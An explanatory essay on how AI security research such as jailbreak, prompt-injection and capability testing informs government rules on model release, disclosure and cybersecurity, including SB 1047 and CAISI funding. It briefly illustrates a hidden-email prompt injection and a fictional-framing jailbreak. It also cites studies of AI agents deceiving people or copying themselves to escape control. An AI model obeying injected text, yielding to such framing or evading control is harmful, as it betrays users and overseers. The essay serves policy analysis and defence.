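# How AI security research informs government rules on model release, disclosure and cybersecurity

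## What AI security research is and which rules use it

AI security research tests AI systems for exploitable weaknesses, safeguard failures and capabilities that could help attackers. Governments increasingly decide when a developer may release an AI model, what the developer must disclose about it and how the developer must secure it. Those decisions depend on facts about the model that this research can provide. These rules mostly concern the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models.

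Governments and scientists use the word "security" differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to shape, defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code. AI security research covers security in this narrower sense, plus the part of safety that concerns misuse. It excludes errors that involve no adversary, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, as well as job losses and copyright.

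Official labels don't reliably show who does what. The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and gave it a new team on criminal misuse (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). Yet the institute's *Our Research Agenda* still includes work on how chatbots persuade people and how society copes with widespread AI use. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety to security, by which it means protecting AI from outside threats (*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

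### What the tests look for

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise her email, and one message contains white text telling the assistant to forward her inbox to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it has a weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm the user. This attack is called prompt injection. The AI Security Institute groups it with data poisoning, where an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, and model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the model directly. All three can give an outsider control over what an otherwise harmless system does.

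Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to embezzle from his employer without the auditors noticing, and it refuses. He asks again, saying it is for a scene in a novel, and gets a usable answer. The user is the adversary in this case, and he has got past a safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input, like the man's second request, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

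Researchers often find such failures, though more in some systems than in others. The AI Security Institute built AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps), and found leading models surprisingly compliant even without a jailbreak. Simple jailbreak templates also worked on the agents, which remained competent enough to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. That work dates from 2025, and the models have since changed. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers widely accessible jailbreaks in two domains: offensive hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some systems resisted the jailbreak families that FAR.AI tried, while others had many weaknesses. FAR.AI chose domains on which developers have spent the most effort, and infers that weak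 safeguards there probably mean weak safeguards elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but FAR.AI did not test it.

Capability tests, by contrast, measure what a model can do when it works as intended. For example, a tester copies a small shop's website, leaves a known hole in the login page and asks a model to break in. If it succeeds, it has a skill that could help an attacker, or help the shop's owner find the hole first. The AI Security Institute describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests, which rise in difficulty to roughly professional level. It supplements these with what it calls expert probing, in which cyber and AI specialists work on the model together, because automated tests often miss the full extent of a model's abilities. It also plans to measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance on a task when a model helps, by comparing less skilled people who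 have a model with similar people who have only the internet. This comparison provides evidence about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

Officials learn little from a finding about a model's safeguards unless they also know what the model can do. A jailbreak is a reason to hold back the release of a model that can break into a hospital network, but it is only an embarrassment for the developer if the model cannot hack anything.

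Much of this work is called red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that the term has a broader meaning in AI than in traditional security. A traditional red team is a group authorised to attack an organisation's systems, while in AI the term also covers outsiders who probe a released product, with or without permission.

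### Who does the testing, and what they can touch

Developers test their own models and can examine everything about them. They publish some of their findings in a system card, a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Everyone else has only the access the developer allows, unless the developer has published the model itself.

Most academics and independent researchers use the same chat window or programming interface as any customer. This is the cheapest form of access, but it limits what they can learn. When a harmful request fails, Longpre and colleagues explain, the researcher often cannot tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut the answer short, and each would need a different fix. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that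 caps on the number of requests can keep the sample too small for firm statistics, and that safeguards can hide the full extent of a model's abilities. Testers who wait for the commercial product also cannot warn anyone before release.

A second form of access gives the tester the model with its safeguards removed. The developer either supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, or switches the classifiers off. The tester still sees only questions and answers, but can now distinguish what the model refuses to do from what it cannot do. That distinction is essential for any claim about capability, because a jailbreak discovered later might get the model to do what it now refuses.

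The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. A tester with full access can watch the model's internal activity and retrain it on new examples. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals exposed dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had missed. They also take seriously developers' worry that an evaluator with this much access could leak trade secrets, reconstruct parts of the model or misuse it. They suggest letting evaluators run such tests through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Testers can also have intermediate access, such as seeing the probability the model assigned to each word.

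Researchers don't need to negotiate access to an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. A doctoral student can study the model nearly as closely as its maker can. An attacker has the same access and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the AI Security Institute considers many safeguards largely infeasible once weights are public. Longpre and colleagues report that outside researchers would rather test the products that millions of people use, but the companies behind closed products rarely grant the deep access that rigorous work requires.

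Government institutes work more closely with developers. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and regularly takes part in pre-release testing of leading models, in which a government or outside body examines a model before its general release. Its American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department that began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent agency access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results.

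Commercial security firms work under contract. Their traditional service is penetration testing, in which authorised experts simulate an attack on a client's systems within limits the client sets. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on terms agreed with the developer.

Those terms include how much time evaluators get, which matters as much as technical depth. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators can try known techniques in a few days, but that is seldom long enough to build a new test, find a bug in it and run it again.

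### Three kinds of rule

Findings of this sort feed into rules on release, rules on disclosure and rules on cybersecurity.

A rule on release determines whether a developer may release a model, when, and to whom. The current US example is President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which sets up a voluntary framework for showing the government a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners get it. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by a classified benchmark. Although the framework is voluntary, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already describes the resulting system as de facto licensing. Tests of capability matter most for release rules, followed closely by tests of safeguards, because a regulator might accept a dangerous capability if the safeguards are strong.

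Disclosure rules determine what a developer must report, to whom and how soon. California's SB 53, for example, has required frontier developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within a fixed time, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act*. Such rules use research and also produce material for it, since outside testers can check the claims developers publish. They differ from coordinated disclosure, an older custom in computer security in which a researcher, rather than the developer, reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed interval.

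Cybersecurity rules aim to protect model weights from theft and to protect other computer systems from attackers who use models. The June order addresses the second aim by instructing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to issue binding directives for defending civilian federal systems. The federal government has so far been less forceful about preventing the theft of weights. A companion memorandum instructs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, and the Congressional Research Service says the likely means are shared information, joint testing and technical support.

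A single finding can matter to rules on cybersecurity, disclosure and model release. If a tester shows that a hidden line in an email can take over an AI assistant, a ministry may want to keep that assistant off its network, a disclosure law may require the developer to report the flaw, and an official reviewing the next version may ask whether the flaw remains.

### From a finding to a rule

There are five steps between AI security research and a government rule. UK AISI's tests of how models respond to criminal requests, including the embezzlement question, are a convenient example.

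1. **Someone funds the research and the law permits it.** In this case a government institute did the work, together with other parts of government. An outsider who wanted to put the same questions to a commercial chatbot would probably breach its terms of service and could lose the account. Longpre and colleagues therefore want developers to offer a safe harbor, a promise (which could also be a legal provision) that good-faith research meeting set conditions will not bring punishment. Good-faith research is testing done to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm.

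2. **A researcher runs a test.** The AI Security Institute wrote requests for help with crime, some plainly harmful and some with innocent uses. It reworded and repeated them to make a large set, put them to a range of models and had another language model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal.

3. **Someone interprets the result.** A high share of substantial replies suggests that refusal training is weak. It does not show that anybody would embezzle more successfully. The Institute itself lists the limits: its tests used text only, measured only compliance, and gave each request a single try.

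4. **The finding reaches an official.** The Institute shares results with policymakers in Britain and abroad, and turns some of them into standards and protocols. It also takes findings straight to developers, who can repair a model without any rule at all. Researchers outside government have to rely on published papers, expert reports, consultations or a mention in a system card. Secrecy can close this step even for insiders' work: the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

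5. **The official acts.** UK AISI cannot do this itself, because it is a research body without regulatory powers. A minister, a regulator or a legislature has to decide that the finding justifies a new duty, a delay or a ban, and may reasonably decide that it does not.

The real process is less orderly than this sequence. Officials sometimes act first and commission the research afterwards, and legislatures influence the first step whenever they vote on a research budget or amend a computer-crime law. The sequence still helps to locate a failure, for example by distinguishing a rule that is bad despite a sound test from one that is bad because nobody was allowed to run the test.

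This raises the questions of whether governments should fund the first step, the research itself, and legally protect the people who do it, and whether the later steps work. The answers depend on each other. If results are weak, stay classified or arrive after the decision, more funding and better legal protection will mostly produce findings that no official uses. If the later steps work well but outsiders can't afford the research or take the legal risk, officials will have to write their rules largely from what developers choose to report about themselves.

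## How much evidence a rule should wait for

Officials have to judge whether a research finding is strong enough to justify a rule and, if they have no finding, whether to wait for one. Hardly anyone in American politics opposes using evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to federal agencies, points out that two administrations with sharply different views on regulation both told agencies to base policy on it. People disagree about how much evidence a rule needs, what kind counts, and what the government may do while it waits. Californians had this argument in 2024 over the bill SB 1047.

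### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that its core requirement was for developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electric grid, and to take reasonable steps against any such ability they found. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

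Wiener was replying to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She complained that the bill tied legal liability to standard tests that nobody had yet developed. She also expected it to put California at some disadvantage for no clear gain, because developers might stop releasing models there, as Meta had just decided to withhold some of its models from Europe over European rules. Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes her view that the bill had "very little public safety benefit".

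Wiener answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that a detailed federal draft on managing such risks already existed. If legislators waited until standards were completely clear, he wrote, they would never legislate. He had a fair reply to the objection that the models had caused no casualties, since people who had tested them were already warning about them. His answer on the tests was weaker, because a legal duty to test protects nobody if no test can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

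Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said a state law might well be warranted if it was "based on empirical evidence and science". He mainly objected to the bill's threshold, which picked out models by their size and cost. He argued that it would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and would burden large ones even when people used them for basic tasks. His objection amounts to a claim that cost predicts danger poorly, which researchers can test without waiting for harm to occur.

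In a California State Senate press release, Wiener denied that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom had asked the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others for a science-based analysis of where frontier models were heading. The resulting document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), treats modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm.

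### What counts as evidence

Li has also joined her Stanford colleague Rishi Bommasani and other scholars in making the academic case for evidence-based AI policy. They note that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials generally want randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled norm and few ways to grade studies or combine conflicting ones, although expert syntheses such as the International AI Safety Report have begun this work.

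Bommasani's group wants evidence that is credible and that officials can act on, so they recommend focusing on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond existing tools. Suppose a sound test shows that a chatbot can accurately explain how to pick a lock. That finding gives an official little basis for action if a search engine gives the same instructions. If the chatbot helps beginners open locks that they could not open with a search engine, the official has a reason to look at the chatbot in particular. Sometimes the better remedy is a measure outside AI. For example, a company that sells biological materials can screen its customers, which reduces both the danger from AI and the danger that existed before it.

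They recommend that officials agree in advance on which finding would trigger which response. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. They also concede that calls for evidence have been misused before. Tobacco companies played up inconclusive studies, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their own reports forecast severe harm.

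The group wants governments to use policy to speed up the research instead of waiting for it. It says that governments should encourage testing before release, and that developers and testers should publish the conditions of each test, including who paid, how long the testers had and whether they were free to report bad results. It would require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public and to governments. It also asks for better monitoring of harm after release and a safe harbor for good-faith researchers.

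### Why the existing evidence is lopsided

An article by Bommasani's group argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, and offered four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks. The best-known reply is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, February 2025). Casper and colleagues found the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. Bommasani's group has since become much more specific, so part of this criticism is out of date, but the larger complaint still applies. If companies and researchers produce a skewed body of evidence, a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some risks.

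Part of the skew comes from what companies choose to publish. In 2023 Microsoft released its Bing Chat chatbot, which sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. No user came to harm, but researchers elsewhere lost the chance to learn from the failure. One case can't show how common this practice is, but companies in general have little to gain from explaining their failures.

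Another part comes from what is easy to measure. Developers can spot a model that insults an ethnic group and train it not to, while subtler prejudice in the same model persists and attracts less attention. Security research has the same problem. The AI Security Institute counted a model's answers about embezzlement, which is much easier than finding out whether those answers help anyone embezzle.

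Casper and colleagues also worry about harms without precedent. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, makes a similar point with Mount St. Helens, a volcano that geologists of the 1980s expected to erupt although it had been quiet for over a century. Both examples are good arguments against waiting for a record of disasters before acting. They don't support acting without evidence, because the engineers had warnings and the geologists had grounds to expect an eruption. Officials should want similar evidence about AI, perhaps from a test in which a model breaks into a replica of a hospital network, even though no model has yet broken into a real one.

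Casper and colleagues' sharpest criticism is that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had company ties that it did not list. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, and the group has since named such ties. These ties are a reason to read the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

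### Rules that restrict and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues propose resolving the dispute by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. If scientists know little about an additive, that may be a reason to delay banning it, but it is not a reason to delay labelling it, because the label helps people find out more.

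The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including registering frontier models with the government, commissioning independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, as of February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of these goals, while Britain and the United States each met one, by having a government institute for AI. California's SB 53, passed later, consists largely of process rules.

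The distinction also narrows the dispute over SB 1047. In a joint letter to the speaker of the California State Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) found no evidentiary basis for such a restrictive law, but welcomed its whistleblower protections and called its public reporting requirements a positive change. They still opposed the bill, although they were already applying something close to the test that Casper and colleagues recommend.

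Casper and colleagues acknowledge that process rules impose burdens, but argue that these are generally far lighter than the burdens of substantive rules and that leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. They give no cost figures. Their claim is easy to believe for registration, which adds little work for a company that has spent $100 million on a model. But an independent risk assessment requires engineers, computing time and outside experts, and the expense is harder for a small firm to bear than for a large one. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted a way for small firms to comply, partly because they feared that a handful of large firms would otherwise influence the rules to protect their own position.

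Even a testing duty meant only to produce information can restrict a developer by delaying a release. If the law requires testers to finish before the model goes on sale, and they take the 20 business days in the European code of practice, the developer loses about a month of sales, even though no official has found anything wrong. The developer loses much less if testers can start on an unfinished version, or if a low-risk model can go on sale while they work.

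A duty to keep records would also influence which models a company releases. The 15 goals include letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company that had recorded a danger and released the model anyway would have a problem in court. Casper and colleagues want that pressure. Some fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones, but they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That answers the objection reasonably well, but it doesn't address the expense to firms of producing reports that nobody reads.

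Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" and stressed that it did not create a licensing system. The bill combined a process rule, the duty to test, with a substantive one, the duty to reduce any danger found, backed by liability. It is therefore more useful to assess each duty separately than to classify whole bills. The assessment should consider how burdensome the duty is and whether the information it produces could change a decision.

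### A worked illustration

The value of a test depends on the decision it informs, as this example with invented figures shows. A regulator can either let a developer release a model now or delay the release while engineers find and fix any danger. Releasing now causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is 10. Delay causes a loss of 5 and removes the danger. Without a test, the regulator should delay, because 5 is less than 10.

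Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the test flags 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones. It passes the other 830, of which 20 are dangerous. Releasing a model that has passed therefore carries an expected loss of about 2.4, which is less than the loss of 5 from delaying it. A flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator delays it. Delaying 170 models adds a loss of 850 and releasing 20 dangerous ones adds 2,000, for a total of 2,850, or 2.85 per model. Without the test the loss was 5 per model, so the test reduces it by 2.15.

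If the test instead catches only 50% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, it passes 860 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Releasing a model that passed then carries an expected loss of about 5.8, which is still more than the loss from delay. The regulator will therefore delay the model whether the test flags it or passes it, so the test is worth nothing. With these figures, a test has to catch about 57% of dangerous models before it is worth anything. A perfect test would be worth 4.5.

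The general formula in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) requires a clean result to multiply the odds of danger by no more than 1/(L × O), where O is the odds before the test and L is the loss from a wrong release divided by the loss from a needless delay. In the paper's illustration, O is 1 to 9. A wrong release causes a loss 95 greater than delay would have, and a needless delay causes a loss of 5, so L is 19 and the limit is 0.47. The 80% test meets this limit because it multiplies the odds by 0.22, but the 50% test multiplies them by 0.56 and does not.

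Research should come before a rule when a plausible result would change the rule and the expected improvement outweighs the expense and delay of the research. If expense and delay add up to 3, even the 80% test is not worth running. If no result researchers could realistically deliver would change the decision, officials should decide now.

How much evidence to wait for also depends on whether the model is released in the meantime. In the illustration, the regulator can hold it back. In practice, requiring evidence before making any rule usually means that the release goes ahead while researchers work. The expected loss is then 10, compared with 5 for delay. The precautionary principle, as *Regulating AI* (2026) describes it, reverses this default by placing the burden of proof on those who promote the technology.

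### Where the illustration is too simple

A regulator who delays a harmless model can allow its release later, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Assigning a larger loss to a dangerous release partly accounts for this difference. If release could cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models before a clean result justified release. Such accuracy is hard to reach when the harm is rare. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds that the model is safe. To satisfy that regulator, the model must answer 915 prompts without a harmful answer if an unsafe model would give one in 100, and about 92,000 if it would give one in 10,000.

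Researchers sometimes cannot responsibly run a realistic test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of abilities that could let AI agents escape human control, such as deceiving people or copying themselves to other computers. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory, and all covered models from mid-2025 or earlier. Strong evidence of real-world behavior may be unobtainable for the most dangerous abilities, because it would be irresponsible to test whether a model can spread across other people's servers by letting it try. Uuk and colleagues therefore oppose a single standard of evidence for all risks, and want weak evidence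 of a grave risk to prompt further testing. They also warn regulators against taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

The illustration also takes the 0.1 for granted, and that is the number people fight over. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there is no past record to check the estimate against. Nor does shared information necessarily bring people together. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) recalls that the same benchmarks, impact assessments and civil society reports led some participants in the debate over the EU's AI Act to favour prohibition and others to favour voluntary rules. The same invented figures show how much the starting belief matters:

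| Believed chance that the model is dangerous | Decision without a test | Worth of the 80% test | Worth of the 50% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Release | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| 10% | Delay | 2.15 | 0 |
| 30% | Delay | 0 | 0 |

Someone who puts the danger at 30% gains nothing from either test, because she would expect a loss of 8.7 from release even after a clean result from the better one. Someone who puts it at 2% would have released the model untested, so even the weak test helps him, because a flag would stop him from releasing it. People who doubt the danger therefore have a reason to support testing, though the sides in the debate over SB 1047 did not divide that way.

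The accuracy of a test is also uncertain. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) works through a case in which a team has 500 versions of a model, only 10 of them fit for release, and releases every version that passes all 12 of its benchmarks. If the benchmarks overlap only a little in what they detect (a correlation of 0.2), the team will release an average of 0.4 unfit versions. If the correlation is 0.4, it will release an average of 4.3. A team that has never measured the overlap doesn't know which number to expect.

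Finally, developers respond to tests, so a test that is worthless as a source of information can still be useful as a deterrent. Suppose the prospect of the 50% test leads developers to fix half of their dangerous models beforehand, at little cost. The share of dangerous models falls to 5%, a clean result now justifies release, and the expected loss drops from 5 to 3.1. Developers can also respond badly. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and a duty to test gives companies more dangers to leave unrecorded. Or a developer may train its model on the known questions until it passes. If that lowers the share of dangerous models the test catches from 80% to 50%, the test loses all its value. A government can guard against this by keeping the questions secret, as the United States does with the classified benchmark for covered frontier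 models, but then outside researchers cannot check whether the test is any good.

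## Public funding for AI security research

Governments can support AI security research by employing testers themselves, giving grants to outside researchers, commissioning work through a science or defence agency, lending researchers computing power, or offering a prize. The method they choose affects who decides whether to publish the results, and so whether anyone outside government can check them before officials base a rule on them.

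### Ways to pay

An in-house institute such as UK AISI or CAISI mainly tests particular models. The government decides what to publish and can change its mind. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* measures the centre's output by the number of reports it publishes on frontier models. NIST expected to publish eight in 2027 with the extra $16 million it requested and four without it. That is $4 million per additional report, although some of the money would presumably pay for tests that only officials see. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

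A researcher with a grant runs the project and normally decides what to publish. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Grants suit questions that take longer to answer, such as how to build a better test, because the work doesn't have to fit around a developer's release date. The funder still influences the research by choosing the topics, and sometimes by setting conditions on the grant. NIST plans to follow new US guidance that bars researchers from spending grant money on publishing results unless a statute requires publication or an agency has approved it in advance. A researcher could still post a paper online for free, but would need another way to pay a journal's fee.

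Research agencies run larger programmes. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports American academic research, chooses among proposals from scientists. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, more often sets a technical goal and hires teams to reach it, and a defence contract can require a review before publication. The NSF may soon have much less money to award. President Trump asked Congress to cut its budget by 54%, and in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a cut of 20%, or $1.5 billion, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). In June, the House Science Committee voted 35–0 for a bill that would direct the NSF to fund fellowships and training in trustworthy AI, with an amendment supporting independent testing. If both measures became law, the NSF would have to take the money for the fellowships and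 training from other research.

Governments also give researchers access to computing power. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and provides computing, data, software and training (Axios, 2024). The House has since passed a spending bill with $30 million in new money for it (MacKenzie, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*). In Britain, the public research funder UKRI lists up to £250 million for cloud computing, announced in July 2025, and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge, announced in January 2026. These sums are far larger than the Challenge Fund, but we can't count them as security spending because they support all kinds of AI research, including work on healthcare and the environment. Academic users generally publish what they like. The extra computing power mostly helps them study open-weight models, because it gives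 them no deeper access to closed ones.

Prizes and bounties are a cheap way for the government to find flaws in an AI system, because it pays only for results, but they are a poor way to measure how safe the system is. Suppose a tax office offers £10,000 to the first person who gets its chatbot to reveal another taxpayer's income. If someone succeeds, the office has found a flaw, and the contest rules will probably give it time to fix it before the winner publishes. If nobody succeeds, the office has learned little, because the chatbot may be secure or the prize may be too small to attract good hackers.

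### What the two institutes receive

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice, and Science Bill*. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

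Press comparisons of American and British funding differ mainly on the American figure. In July 2026 Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15 million and the UK AI Security Institute's at almost six times as much, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million. Transformer's figure for CAISI includes half of a $10 million loan that the center is spreading over two years. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gave CAISI $10 million and put the ratio at about one to eight, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Although the two British figures are close, they are uncertain because both ratios are press estimates and the institute's website mentions only "substantial funding".

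The $10 million figure is better for comparing regular budgets. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal computer systems. The agency that runs the fund has preferred full repayment since May 2025, although it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. If CAISI has to repay the whole loan, it will owe the equivalent of a year's appropriation.

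The administration wants to spend more on CAISI. NIST asked for $27 million for 2027, including an existing base of $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two agency officials, put the total at $28 million, apparently because the officials measured the increase from the 2026 budget rather than from the inflation-adjusted base in the formal request. The money would create 34 posts with salaries of up to $169,279, including two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

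This was the only programme increase in NIST's request, which would have cut the agency's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The proposed cuts included $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy research. Together with the cuts at the NSF, these changes would shift American AI security research towards a single government centre and away from the universities and laboratories that could check its work.

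### Two proposals to enlarge CAISI

The executive branch created CAISI, and a future administration could close it just as easily. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to write it into law because he thinks it unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In June 2026 he and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, which would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

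Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, gives another reason: a procedural rule barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by House appropriators. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, agreed that the sum was too low and suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be higher than any of the amendments proposed. The committee then approved the bill 29–0 with the $20 million unchanged.

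The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on June 4. The draft would authorise that amount each year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would also let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the usual government limits. This would help with the recruitment problem that Kratsios described.

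| Sum for CAISI | Fiscal years | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Appropriated by Congress |
| About $15 million | 2026 | Transformer's estimate, including half of the loan |
| $27 million | 2027 | Requested by the administration |
| $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | AI Security and Innovation Act, approved in committee |
| $100 million a year | 2027–2029 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft |

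Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills instead of introducing it as one. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, and most Democrats disliked a provision overriding state laws on AI development. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills that cleared the science committee had reached the House floor by September 17, although Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January. Trahan may now advance the frontier safety part, the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

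Bills that Congress has not passed by January will lapse. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* records that the science committee considered a similar bill to establish the centre in 2024. That bill lapsed, so unanimous support in committee is a poor guide to whether CAISI will get its statute. CAISI's 2027 budget was also unsettled in November, a month into the fiscal year, when the Senate's version was still in committee.

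### The case for public money

The US government crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses it to set national safety standards, according to ABC News. Every driver benefits, but a carmaker has little reason to pay for a public list of its own cars' weak points. AI security research has the same problem. A company that finds a general defence against prompt injection can sell a safer product, but it can't easily charge others who learn from its discovery, so companies left to themselves will probably do too little of this work.

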